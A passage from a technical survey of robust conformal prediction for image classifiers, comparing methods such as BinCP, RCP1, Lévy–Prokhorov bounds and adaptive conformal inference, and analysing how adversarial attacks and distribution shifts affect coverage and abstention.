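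The defender can fix p in advance and calibrate t. With 999 calibration photographs and a 90% target, t is the lowest cutoff at which the true label qualifies on at least 900 of them. This is ordinary split conformal prediction with the p-quantile of a label's noisy scores as the score, so coverage on clean inputs is at least 90%.

With p = 0.9 and r/σ = 0.5, a perturbation can reduce a share of 90% to no less than 78%, so the defender makes the prediction set robust by including every label that passes on at least 78% of the copies of the received photograph. Since p is the same for every photograph and label, the defender calculates this threshold only once, whereas CAS needs at least one bound per calibration example.

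Counting passes also reduces the sampling correction, because exact confidence intervals exist for counts. If a label passes on all 150 copies, its true share is at least 95.5% with 99.9% confidence under the exact interval. Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of only 84.8%. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report small sets on CIFAR-10 with about 150 copies, while CAS sets grow sharply with fewer than 2,000 copies.

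The method also removes the requirement that the score lie between 0 and 1. Defenders could calibrate on a network's raw outputs, for example, although later experiments found no benefit. More usefully, BinCP works with any certificate for a two-way classifier, including those for other kinds of noise and other distances. For some of these, the defender can compute the share exactly and needs no sampling correction.

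### One noisy copy

A classifier that needs 150 runs per answer is still too slow for many uses. RCP1, which Zargarbashi and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs only one run. It adds noise once to each calibration input and each new input, then applies ordinary split conformal prediction but with a higher target coverage.

Earlier methods bound the score of each label. RCP1 instead bounds the probability that the whole procedure covers the true label, where part of the randomness comes from the noise on the new input. For one clean photograph and a fixed threshold, let c be the probability, over that noise, that the set contains the true label. Whether it does is a yes-or-no function of the noisy photograph, so the Gaussian bound applies. After a perturbation of length r, the probability is still at least

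Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − r/σ).

The defender does not know c for any photograph. Calibration ensures only that c averages at least 90%. The bound is a convex function of c, meaning that its graph curves upwards, so for a given average c, variation between photographs can only raise the bound's average. If c is 100% for half the photographs and 80% for the rest, the bound is 100% for the first half and 63% for the others, or 82% on average. The worst case is that c is 90% for every photograph, which gives a bound of 78%.

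Calibrating at 90% with r/σ = 0.5 therefore guarantees only about 78% coverage under attack. To guarantee 90%, the defender runs the calculation in the other direction:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + 0.5) = Φ(1.28 + 0.5) = 0.963.

Calibrating at about 96.3% is enough. With 999 calibration photographs, the threshold is the 963rd smallest noisy score instead of the 900th. The defender does not need to correct for sampling error, because the method does not involve estimating an average.

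The argument extends to other kinds of error. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested it on street scenes, where a program marks the pixels that may belong to a car. The program should miss at most 15% of the car's pixels on average, but at a radius of 0.06 and σ = 0.25, the defender has to calibrate for about 10%. The stricter calibration reduced the share of missed pixels from 14.0% to 8.3% but increased the marked area from 8.3% to 11.0% of the image. These results come from a single run with 100 calibration images.

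### Set sizes under matching conditions

The table compares results at a 90% target, using the simple score and the networks that Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images, ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. "Transformed" means RSCP+ with post-training transformation, and its ImageNet row also uses the Bernstein bound. The table omits CAS because its main experiments used the cumulative score.

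| Dataset | σ | Radius | Method | Noisy copies | Average set size |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.125 | RSCP+ | 256 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.125 | RSCP+, transformed | 256 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.12 | BinCP | 50 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.12 | BinCP | 200 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.12 | RCP1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | BinCP | 200 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | RCP1 | 1 | 5.3 |
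| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.75 | BinCP | 200 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.75 | RCP1 | 1 | 10 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.25 | RSCP+, transformed | 256 | 59 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.25 | RCP1 | 1 | 34 |

At the smallest radius, the transformed version of RSCP+ does as well as BinCP with 200 copies, so BinCP mainly saves computation there. With a single run, RCP1 gives slightly larger sets on CIFAR-10 and clearly smaller ones on ImageNet. Comparisons between RSCP+ and the other methods are approximate because the papers divide their data differently.

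RCP1 fails abruptly at a radius of 0.75, where r/σ is 1.5 and the required calibration level is 99.7%. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 10% of 2,048 images for calibration, or about 205. With so few, no finite threshold can guarantee more than 205/206, or 99.5%, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set includes every label. The size of the calibration set therefore affects performance at large radii, although Zargarbashi and colleagues write that it ultimately makes no difference. BinCP avoids the 99.5% limit because it keeps calibrating at 90% and lowers the required share of passes instead.

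The sets also grow quickly with the radius. At a radius of 0.5, the average CIFAR-10 set holds four or five of the ten labels. These networks date from 2019, and better ones give smaller sets.

Average set size can also be misleading when a dataset has many labels. The RCP1 sets on ImageNet contain 34 labels on average, but 29% of them have five or fewer and 8% have at most one. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that a method returning 100 labels for every input would be useless. A method that returns one label half the time and all 1,000 otherwise could be useful, even though its average is larger.

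The time RCP1 saves can be used to run a larger network. Zargarbashi and colleagues also ran RCP1 with a diffusion model that removes the noise and a large vision transformer that classifies the result. Running this once on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs took 33 seconds in total on a single H100 processor. BinCP with 128 copies, which gives sets of similar size on ImageNet, would take 71 minutes.

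They also report that RCP1 gives smaller sets than Jeary and colleagues got from verification or Massena and colleagues got from Lipschitz networks, at the small radii those methods can handle. RCP1 has an advantage in this comparison because its vision transformer labels 97.9% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The size of the network probably accounts for part of the difference in set size.

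### A guarantee that depends on fresh noise

RCP1's guarantee is weaker than those of the other methods. With RSCP+, CAS or BinCP, if the ordinary set for the clean photograph contains the true label, the robust set for every altered version does too, apart from a small probability of sampling error. RCP1 guarantees only that coverage is at least 90% on average over the noise. Even without an attack, the set for a given photograph may contain the true label under one draw of noise and omit it under the next.

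The coverage guarantee also requires that the adversary choose their change to the new input without knowing the noise the defender will add to it. They may know the network, the threshold and even the noise added during calibration, because the bound holds for any fixed threshold. But if they know the noise for the new input, they can treat the noisy photograph as an ordinary fixed input and search for a small change that pushes the true label out of the set. The Gaussian bound then no longer applies, and the guarantee fails.

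This could easily happen by accident. A developer might fix the random seed to make results reproducible, or reuse one noise pattern to save time, and an adversary who learned the seed or the pattern could exploit it.

Fresh noise also helps an adversary who can submit the same input repeatedly. If the set for an altered photograph contains the true label under 90% of draws, ten submissions have a 65% chance of producing at least one miss. Repeated submissions help the adversary much less against BinCP, whose sets vary less because each one depends on many noisy copies. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, RCP1's sets for the same photograph varied considerably more in size than those of BinCP with 150 copies. A system that answers only when the set has one label could therefore answer on one submission of a photograph and abstain on the next.

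## Weaker guarantees for average attacks, shifted distributions and long sequences

Robust prediction sets grow quickly with the size of the perturbation ball, mainly because they have to allow for its worst point. Ordinary disturbances such as fog or camera noise almost never hit that point, so a defender who worries more about them than about an adversary may accept a weaker guarantee in return for smaller sets. Other weak guarantees extend beyond a perturbation ball to inputs that resemble no calibration example. The defender can choose a guarantee that holds for most perturbations of an input, for every distribution close enough to the calibration data, or for a long sequence as a whole.

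### Most perturbations instead of all of them

Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, replace the adversary with random noise. They draw a perturbation ε from a fixed distribution over the ball, independently of the input x, and require

Pr[ C(x + ε) contains y ] ≥ 1 − α.

Probabilistically robust coverage takes the probability over both the perturbation and the example. Worst-case robust coverage implies this property, but the converse is false.

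Their method takes quantiles twice. The defender chooses a margin s between 0 and α and proceeds as follows.

1. Draw many random perturbations of each calibration input and score the true label on every copy.
2. For each calibration input, find the value that a share (1 − α)/(1 − α + s) of these scores do not exceed.
3. Sort the n values and take the k-th smallest as τ, where k is (1 − α + s)(n + 1) rounded up.
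4. Score new inputs as usual.

With α = 0.1, s = 0.05 and 999 calibration photographs, the share in the second step is 0.9/0.95, or 94.7%, and τ is the 950th smallest value. At least 95% of new photographs keep their true label in the set under at least 94.7% of perturbations, and multiplying the two shares gives the 90% target. This calculation treats the quantiles over perturbations as exact, but they have a sampling error that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of draws.

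The method works with any score and adds no running time on new inputs. However, a simpler procedure also meets the stated definition. If the defender adds one random perturbation to each calibration photograph, the noisy calibration and test photographs are exchangeable, and ordinary split conformal prediction reaches 90% coverage without a second quantile. The second quantile does give some control over how the misses spread across photographs.

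Ghosh and colleagues tested the method with perturbations of length up to 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and up to 0.25 on ImageNet. Under random perturbations, ordinary prediction sets fell short of the 90% coverage target. RSCP, the smoothing method of Gendler and colleagues, far exceeded it, and its sets averaged about 30 labels on CIFAR-100 and 60 on ImageNet under the cumulative score. The new method stayed close to 90%, with sets about 20 labels smaller than RSCP's on both datasets.

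These results come from a setting that covers 90% of the perturbations of each photograph. By the formula above, that setting requires s = 0.1. τ would then be the 1,000th smallest of 999 values, which does not exist, so every set would contain every label. The reported sets are much smaller, so the experiments probably used a lower rank than the theorem requires, and they support the method only as a heuristic.

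High coverage under random perturbations is also very weak evidence of coverage against an adversary. Suppose that the score of the true label rises steadily in one direction, and that the label leaves the set once the photograph has moved 0.0125 that way, a tenth of the permitted 0.125. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 dimensions, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to the harmful one, and fewer than one random perturbation in 50 million moves the photograph far enough to remove the label. The set therefore contains the true label for almost every perturbation in the ball, but an adversary who follows the score's gradient can remove it by moving the photograph only 0.0125.

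Ghosh and colleagues also allow the test noise to differ from the calibration noise by some amount d, and they raise the share in the second step by d to compensate. That share cannot exceed 100%, so in the example d can be at most 5.3%. An adversary who always picks an uncovered perturbation concentrates all the probability where random noise puts almost none, which makes d close to 1. (The theorem compares the two noise densities point by point, but the argument needs d to bound the difference for every set of perturbations.)

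They did test a version of the method intended for worst-case inputs against the many-step attack PGD, adapted to smoothed classifiers. Coverage stayed within two percentage points of 90%, and on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet the sets had over ten fewer labels than those of RSCP. However, this result covers only one attack, and RSCP's sets are larger because they protect against every perturbation in the ball.

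### Total variation distance

Another way to weaken the guarantee is to let test examples come from any distribution Q close to the calibration distribution P. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It also equals the smallest share of examples from P that one must replace to obtain Q.

Ordinary conformal prediction already has a guarantee in terms of total variation distance. For a fixed threshold τ, "the true label scores at most τ" is an event, so its probabilities under P and Q differ by at most the total variation distance between them. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) uses this argument to show that coverage falls by at most that distance. If someone replaces 5% of the inputs, sets with a 90% target still cover the true label at least 85%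 of the time.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, extend the idea to calibration examples that differ among themselves, such as measurements from different years. The defender gives each example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted quantile of the scores. The loss of coverage is then at most

(sum of wᵢ · dᵢ) / (1 + sum of wᵢ),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole data sequence and the same sequence with example i and the test example swapped. For independent examples, dᵢ is at most 2t − t², where t is the distance between the distributions of those two examples.

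Suppose that 499 calibration photographs are old, with t = 0.3, and 500 are recent, with t = 0.02. With equal weights, the bound allows coverage to fall by 27 percentage points. Giving each old photograph a weight of 0.1 lowers the bound to 8 points. The defender has to choose the weights without looking at the data. If the data are exchangeable, the method keeps its full coverage. On records of Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed near the target.

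Weighting the calibration examples does not help against an attack when they are all clean, because none is closer to the attacked input than the others. Total variation distance is also a poor measure of an attack. If an adversary adds a faint pattern to every photograph, the resulting images may never occur in clean data. The distance is then 1, and the bound allows coverage of zero. Barber and colleagues have a sharper bound that compares only the scores, which may change less than the images do. But Gendler and colleagues saw coverage fall from 90% to about 30% on CIFAR-10, so the distance between clean and attacked scores was at least about 0.6.

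### Weighting by likelihood ratio

If the defender knows how the mixture of inputs has changed, a different kind of weighting restores full coverage. In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues proposed weighting each calibration example by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of its input under the test distribution divided by its probability under the calibration distribution. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a diagnostic model for which infants make up half the calibration scans but 5% of those in the clinic. An infant's scan gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and an adult's gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9.

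The guarantee requires the correct ratio, an unchanged relation between inputs and labels, and test inputs that could all have occurred in calibration, since otherwise there is nothing to weight. An unknown attack can violate all three conditions. As with the peer conversations of Hu and Su, the adversary can change the attack after the defender has estimated the ratio. Attacked photographs may have no counterpart among clean ones. If they do, the labels may differ. For example, an altered photograph of a cat may match clean photographs of dogs, and giving those more weight provides no information about cats.

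Estimating the ratio is difficult even without an attack. Correia and Louizos tested learned ratios on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions at five levels of severity. They used 300 labelled clean photographs for calibration and 300 unlabelled corrupted ones to estimate the weights. At the highest severity, average coverage was 29.8% without weights and 48.2% with learned ratios, against a target of 90%.

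For a classifier, the defender knows every label's score on an unlabelled photograph, but not which label is true. They propose using these scores to construct a low and a high estimate of the distribution of true-label scores, then choosing weights that minimise a bound on the loss of coverage. The better of two versions raised coverage to 84.0% at the highest severity, with sets averaging 266 labels. The bound applies to the loss averaged over all possible coverage targets, so it gives no guarantee for the 90% target.

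Much of the difficulty comes from the classifier. On the most heavily corrupted photographs, a threshold that gave about 90% coverage produced sets averaging 339 of the 1,000 labels. Choosing that threshold in practice would require the photographs' true labels. No weighting scheme could have produced small, valid sets there, because weighting changes only the threshold, not the ranking of the labels.

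### Balls of distributions

A defender who cannot estimate the shift can assume a limit on its size and prepare for the worst distribution within that limit. Cauchois and colleagues did this with f-divergences, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which average a function of the likelihood ratio. Their procedure raises the calibration level until the prediction sets reach the target coverage even under the worst distribution within the limit.

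The worst distribution gives less probability to the inputs that the sets cover and more to those they miss. With a Kullback–Leibler divergence of up to 0.05, it can reduce coverage from 96.9% to 90%. A defender who wants 90% coverage therefore calibrates at about 97%.

A ball of this kind suits a clinic whose mixture of patients changes, but it leaves out most attacks. A finite Kullback–Leibler divergence means Q only reweights inputs that P could already produce. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* that such balls exclude any shift that moves examples to inputs P could not produce, however small the move.

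Their own ball allows both small moves and replacement. Each of its distributions can be produced by taking a clean example, moving it by at most ε with probability at least 1 − ρ, and otherwise replacing it with anything. An adversary can tailor both the move and the decision to replace to the example. When ρ = 0, only small moves remain, as in an ordinary perturbation ball. The distance is then the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the farthest that any part of one distribution must move to form the other. When ε = 0, only replacement remains, and the ball limits the total variation distance to ρ.

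The effect on coverage follows in two steps. Suppose that no permitted move raises a score by more than 0.1, and let F(t) be the share of clean true-label scores that are at most t. After the moves, at least a share F(q − 0.1) of the true labels still score at most q. Replacing a fraction ρ of the examples can remove at most that fraction, so coverage at the threshold q is at least

F(q − 0.1) − ρ.

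For 90% coverage with ρ = 0.05, the defender needs F(q − 0.1) = 0.95. The calibration level rises from 90% to 95%, and the threshold then rises by another 0.1. With 999 calibration scores and a small correction for sampling, the defender takes the 952nd smallest score and adds 0.1. If that score is 0.85, the new threshold is 0.95, and a label needs a probability of only 0.05, instead of 0.2, to enter the set. Once ρ reaches α, here 10%, no finite threshold is enough, because the adversary can give every replaced example an arbitrarily high score.

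Aolaritei and colleagues derive the 0.1 from a Lipschitz bound on the score, which an ordinary network does not provide in a useful form. A defender can instead choose a budget for the scores directly, but then nobody knows which changes to a photograph it covers.

Average coverage also hides how the errors are divided between attacked and unattacked inputs. With ρ = 0.05, the sets can miss the true label on every replaced input and still meet the 90% guarantee, because they cover the true label on 94.7% of the other inputs. Calibrating at 95% offsets the misses by raising coverage on those other inputs, so it does not protect the victims of the attack. The adversary also controls ρ on any open service, where submitting more inputs may cost almost nothing.

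### Results on corrupted photographs

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested several of these thresholds on ImageNet-C. In each of 200 trials, they calibrated on 1,000 clean photographs and tested on corrupted versions of the other 49,000. They aimed for 90% coverage on average, and also checked whether coverage reached at least 90% in at least 90% of the trials.

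The table shows the mildest level of motion blur. The Wasserstein method adds 0.008 to the threshold, while the Lévy–Prokhorov methods assume ρ = 0.02 and add 0.002. Two of them also allow for an unlucky calibration set, one by choosing a higher rank among the calibration scores and the other by adding a further 0.02 to the threshold. A set is vacuous if it contains all 1,000 labels.

| Method | Mean coverage | Trials with at least 90% | Median set size | Trials with vacuous sets |
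|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary sets | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Wasserstein, higher rank | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 | 3% |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, Aolaritei and colleagues | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, higher rank | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, extra 0.02 | 96.7% | 98.0% | 10.7 | 34% |

The vacuous sets occur because a constant is added to the threshold while the score cannot exceed 1. At a high calibration level, the threshold is already close to 1. If it is 0.985, adding 0.02 raises it to 1.005, and every label enters every set. A defender who looked only at the median of 10.7 labels would not notice that a third of the calibration sets produced vacuous prediction sets. Long and colleagues found that prediction sets grew steeply with the amount added to the threshold but slowly with ρ, which raises the rank. They therefore recommend accounting for most of the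 shift through ρ when the score is bounded.

The budgets deserve scepticism because Long and colleagues chose them so that the method of Aolaritei and colleagues would reach 90% coverage at the mildest severity. Its 90.7% coverage is therefore partly a result of tuning. Someone without labelled corrupted photographs cannot choose a budget this way. With the same budgets, the higher-rank version of the Lévy–Prokhorov method still met both requirements at the second level of severity for noise, blur and fog, but every method deteriorated after that. Under the heaviest corruption, the version with the extra 0.02 did best, but it reached 90% coverage in only about 40% of trials, and did so by returning vacuous sets. For comparison, the coverage of ordinary sets under Gaussian noise fell from 87% at the lowest severity to 50% at the highest.

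These corruptions change a photograph without regard to the classifier. An attack of the same size can raise the true label's score much further, so a budget tuned on fog does not support claims about attacks.

### Long-run coverage on any sequence

Some guarantees require neither a bound on distance nor an assumption about the data distribution. Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for data that drift over time. Its guarantee holds for every sequence of inputs and labels, including one that an adversary chooses in response to earlier prediction sets, but it ensures only that the share of sets that miss the true label will be close to α over many rounds.

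The method replaces the fixed α with a level αₜ that changes after every round. In round t, the defender computes the threshold with αₜ, returns the set and then learns the true label. Let eₜ be 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 if it contained it. The next level is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − eₜ),

where γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001. If the level starts at 0.1 and there are 999 calibration scores, one miss moves the threshold from the 900th smallest score to the 909th. Nine hits move it back.

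When the level falls below 0, the set contains every label, so the next round is a hit and the level rises. When it exceeds 1, the set is empty, so the next round is a miss and the level falls. Each step is shorter than γ, so the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ · (αT − number of misses), for t = T.

Dividing by γT shows that the share of misses differs from α by exactly the total change in the level, divided by γT. The level starts at α₁ and ends between −γ and 1 + γ, so the difference is at most

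(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

For α₁ = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 0.91/100, or about 0.009. The limit on excess misses is tighter, which favours the defender. Misses can exceed the target rate only if the level falls, and it can fall only from 0.1 to −0.01, so the excess is at most 0.11/100, or 0.0011. Coverage over the 10,000 rounds therefore lies between 89.89% and 90.91%, whatever the adversary does and however poor the classifier is.

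### Full sets and empty sets

There is reason to be suspicious of a guarantee this broad, because a forecaster that ignores the input can meet it. Suppose the forecaster returns all ten labels in nine rounds out of every ten and the empty set in the tenth. Over 10,000 rounds, its sets contain the true label exactly 90% of the time on any sequence, so it meets the 90% target more precisely than adaptive conformal inference does. It uses no classifier or calibration data, and a rule that accepts only single-label sets would never accept any of its predictions.

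On ordinary data, adaptive conformal inference behaves much better, because its sets come from a real classifier and the level stays near α. But an adversary can force it into nearly the same pattern by choosing an omitted label as the true one whenever the set omits any. Starting from 0.1, twelve misses in a row bring the level to −0.008, and the set then contains every label. After nine hits the level is back to 0.001, where the threshold is the largest calibration score. If the set then omits any label, the adversary causes another miss and the level returns to −0.008. From then on, the classifier returns nine full sets for every miss, and coverage is 90%.

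An adversary can also choose when the misses occur. If they first submit 500 very clear photographs and all are hits, the level rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The defender then uses the 400th smallest calibration score instead of the 900th, and the sets are small. The adversary can then cause 67 misses in a row before the set contains every label. The bound allows this because only 11.8% of the 567 rounds are misses, even though every set in the last 67 rounds is wrong.

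A larger step size improves the bound but can make the sets worse. With γ = 0.1, the bound for 10,000 rounds falls to 0.001, but two misses are enough to lower the level from 0.1 to −0.08 and force full sets. The bound is therefore little help in choosing γ, which depends on how fast the data are likely to change and how much variation in set size the user can tolerate.

In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) reject adaptive conformal prediction for robots that plan routes among moving obstacles, because a guarantee that holds on average over time does not ensure safety at any particular moment. The same objection applies to a classifier whenever one wrong answer can do serious harm.

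### Coverage within groups and thresholds

Like marginal coverage, the long-run guarantee concerns only an overall average, so it can hold even if the sets always miss the true label for one group. In 2022, Bastani and colleagues proposed a stronger requirement called multivalid coverage. The defender lists groups in advance, such as infants, women and patients of one hospital, and the groups may overlap. For each group, among the rounds that used roughly the same threshold, the share of sets containing the true label must approach 1 − α.

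The condition on thresholds rules out the forecaster that ignores its input. Its coverage is 100% in the rounds where it returns all labels and zero in the others, so it is far from 90% in both. The method meets the requirement by recording how far coverage has strayed for each group and threshold, then choosing the next threshold so that these errors tend to cancel. Sometimes it chooses at random between two neighbouring values. The adversary may know the whole procedure but not the outcome of the next random choice.

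Finer guarantees need longer sequences. If a group makes up 1% of 10,000 rounds and the method uses 20 different thresholds equally often, only five rounds fall into each combination, and a coverage rate over five rounds means very little. The guarantees also apply only to listed groups, so an adversary who finds a kind of input that the classifier handles badly and that no listed group isolates can still concentrate the misses there.

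### The need for true labels

All these sequential methods use the true label of each input to update, and many systems never receive it. A user may not find out that an answer was wrong, and an intrusion that a detector misses may go unnoticed. If people label only the inputs on which the classifier abstained, αₜ changes only in response to those inputs. The bound then applies only to the labelled rounds, and wrong answers that the system accepted can accumulate without changing the threshold.

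Late labels also let an adversary repeat an effective attack before the level begins to fall. If each label arrives 100 rounds after the prediction, the adversary can use the attack 100 times in the meantime.

An adversary can also attack the feedback, because many services rely on users to report errors and the adversary may be one of them. With γ = 0.01 and a starting level of 0.1, twelve false reports of misses are enough to make the next set contain every label, without altering any input. Starting from 0.1 again, 500 false reports of hits raise the level to 0.6, which shrinks the sets for everyone. The guarantee still holds for the labels the defender was given, but these are no longer the true labels.

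## Abstaining when the prediction set is too large

A system that has to give a single label can answer when the prediction set contains exactly one label and abstain otherwise. Robust coverage then limits wrong answers as a share of all inputs, even under attack. Wrong answers can still make up a much larger share of the answers given, and an adversary can increase that share without causing any new errors.

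### From coverage to wrong answers

Under this rule, a wrong answer means that the set contains one label and the true label is a different one. Every wrong answer is therefore a miss. Robust coverage keeps misses to at most a share α of inputs, whichever points of the perturbation balls the adversary chooses, so

accepted-error rate ≤ α.

Dividing both sides by the acceptance rate gives

selective risk ≤ α / acceptance rate,

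where the acceptance rate is the one under attack. With α = 0.05 and an acceptance rate of 60%, at most 8.3% of the answers are wrong. If an attack reduces acceptance to 10%, the bound rises to 50%. At an acceptance rate of 5% or less, every answer could be wrong.

An attack can reach this bound. Suppose a system answers only when the prediction set has one label. Out of 1,000 photographs, 550 get a set with only the correct label, 50 get a set with only a wrong label, and 400 get larger sets that include the correct label. Coverage is 95%, and 50 of the 600 answers are wrong. An adversary then adds a second label to the sets of 500 photographs that had correct answers. Coverage is still 95%, but the system now gives only 100 answers, 50 of them wrong. An operator who pays for each mistake pays no more than before, but someone who receives an answer can trust it much less, because the share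 of wrong answers has risen from about 8% to 50%.

A low acceptance rate also magnifies the effect of random variation in calibration. With 999 calibration examples and α = 0.05, the miss rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If the miss rate is 6% instead of 5%, the bound on selective risk at 10% acceptance rises from 50% to 60%.

The defender can choose a smaller α to compensate. Keeping selective risk below 5% at an acceptance rate of 40% requires α = 0.02. But a smaller α also enlarges the prediction sets, so the defender has to measure the acceptance rate again.

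### Empty sets

The one-label rule also abstains when the set is empty. An empty set means that every label scored above the threshold, which does not show that the photograph belongs to none of the ten classes. How to interpret an empty set depends on the score used.

When the score is one minus the probability, a set is empty if no label has a high enough probability, as with the murky photograph whose ten probabilities were all close to 0.1. The cumulative score can instead give an empty set when the classifier is nearly certain. If it counts each probability in full, the top label's score equals its own probability, so a photograph with a probability of 0.97 for "cat" gets an empty set at a threshold of 0.93. A defender who uses this version should always include the top label in the set.

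An empty set never contains the true label, so it counts toward the misses that α allows. If α is 0.05 and 2% of sets are empty, at most 3% of inputs can get a single wrong label. The system could answer with the top label whenever the set is empty and its accepted-error rate would still be at most α, because the coverage guarantee already counts those inputs as misses. Answering is sensible for the photograph with 0.97 for "cat" but unwise for the murky one.

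Robust sets are empty less often because they include labels with lower probabilities. In the ten-class example with a cutoff of 0.1, they are never empty, since the largest of ten probabilities is always at least 0.1.

### Attacks that reverse the ranking of confidence

An adversary can damage abstention without changing any of the classifier's top labels. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced an attack that does this, called ACE (attack on confidence estimation).

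1. Find the direction in which a small change to the pixels most increases the classifier's confidence in its top label.
2. If the top label is correct, move the image against this direction, which lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, move the image along it, which raises the confidence.
3. If the move changes the top label, halve the step and try again.

Accuracy does not change, so an operator who monitors only accuracy will not notice the change in confidence. But a system that answers when its confidence is high will now tend to answer when it is wrong.

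Galil and El-Yaniv attacked EfficientNet-B0, a common image classifier, by changing each colour value in ImageNet images by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 77.67%, but its selective risk, averaged over all possible acceptance rates, rose from 6.9% to 55.3%. The worst possible average at this accuracy is about 55.8%, which occurs when the classifier is more confident in every wrong label than in any correct one. The attack came close to this worst case, so a user who accepted only the most confident 20% of predictions would have received almost all errors.

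The average change in that test was 0.0026 per colour value, less than the smallest step in an ordinary image file (0.0039), so the attack might weaken if the adversary had to save the image first. Larger changes also work, and the adversary does not need the network's weights. ACE raised the same classifier's average selective risk to 30.1% with an average change of 0.029, using a group of other networks as a stand-in for the classifier.

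Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network that learns which inputs to reject. On CIFAR-10, at an acceptance rate of 77.8%, the attack raised the error rate among accepted images from 0.67% to 8.29%. The network mislabelled 6.46% of all images, which is equivalent to 8.3% of the number accepted (6.46/77.8), so after the attack it accepted almost every image it mislabelled.

The ACE attack requires knowing which predictions are correct. An adversary without the true labels can estimate them with a more accurate model, or ignore correctness and raise the confidence of whichever label they prefer. In Galil and El-Yaniv's example, a lender approves loans only when its model is confident, and an attacker raises the model's confidence in approval for every applicant.

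A small prediction set is no evidence that an input is clean. The set depends on the probabilities the classifier assigns to the input it receives, and an adversary can influence those. An adversary who wants the system to accept a wrong label will look for a change to the input that leaves only that label in the set, so attacked inputs may have single-label sets more often than clean ones.

ACE raises confidence in wrong labels and lowers confidence in correct ones. Robust prediction sets limit the first effect. Suppose the ordinary set for a photograph of a cat is "dog" and "cat", and "dog" is the top label. Raising the confidence in "dog" with a change inside the perturbation ball cannot remove "cat" from the robust set. The adversary can produce wrong single-label sets only for inputs whose ordinary set lacks the true label before the attack, and these make up at most a fraction α of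 all inputs. Lowering confidence in correct labels can still force the system to abstain.

### When an attack can force an abstention

To bound selective risk under attack, the defender needs to know how far an attack can lower the acceptance rate. The defender can determine this using the test-time construction of robust sets. For an input x, the robust set C_r(x) contains every label whose lowest score within distance r of x is at most τ, and C₀(x) is the ordinary set.

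Suppose that the adversary moves a clean input x to x̃, a distance of at most r. Every point within r of x̃ is then within 2r of x. If a label's score falls to τ or below somewhere near x̃, it therefore does so somewhere in the larger ball around x. With exact score bounds, this gives

C₀(x) ⊆ C_r(x̃) ⊆ C₂ᵣ(x).

Robust coverage follows from the left-hand inclusion, while the right-hand one limits how far an attack can enlarge the set. If C₂ᵣ(x) contains a single label and C₀(x) is not empty, all three sets are identical, and no attack within r can force an abstention or change the answer. If C₀(x) were empty, an attack might produce an empty set, and the system would abstain.

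For example, suppose a change of length r can move any probability by at most 0.05. The ordinary cutoff of 0.2 then falls to 0.15 for radius r and to 0.10 for radius 2r.

- A photograph with 0.92 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog" is safe. An attack can raise "dog" to at most 0.10, which is below 0.15.
- A photograph with 0.85 for "cat" and 0.11 for "dog" gets a single label when nobody has altered it. An attack that raises "dog" to 0.16 adds a second label and forces an abstention.

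If a change of length r could move a probability by 0.1, as in the earlier examples, the cutoff for 2r would be zero. C₂ᵣ would then contain every label, so the argument would not show that any photograph is protected.

The factor of two is unavoidable when the bounds are exact. Suppose C₀(x) contains only "cat", but C₂ᵣ(x) also contains "dog". Then "dog" has a score of at most τ at some point z within 2r of x. The midpoint between x and z is within r of both, so the robust set there contains both labels. An adversary who submits the midpoint forces an abstention.

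A defender can estimate the protected share from clean, unlabeled photographs. Suppose 60% of the photographs have a single label at radius r, and 42% have both a single label at 2r and a non-empty ordinary set. Then no attack within r can reduce acceptance below 42%. With α = 0.05, selective risk under attack is at most 0.05/0.42, or 11.9%.

Bounds from a neural-network verifier are usually not exact. They may be looser at x̃ than at x, so Cᵣ(x̃) may contain labels that C₂ᵣ(x) does not. The argument still works for a Lipschitz network, where the same limit on change per unit of distance applies everywhere, and for smoothed scores, apart from sampling error.

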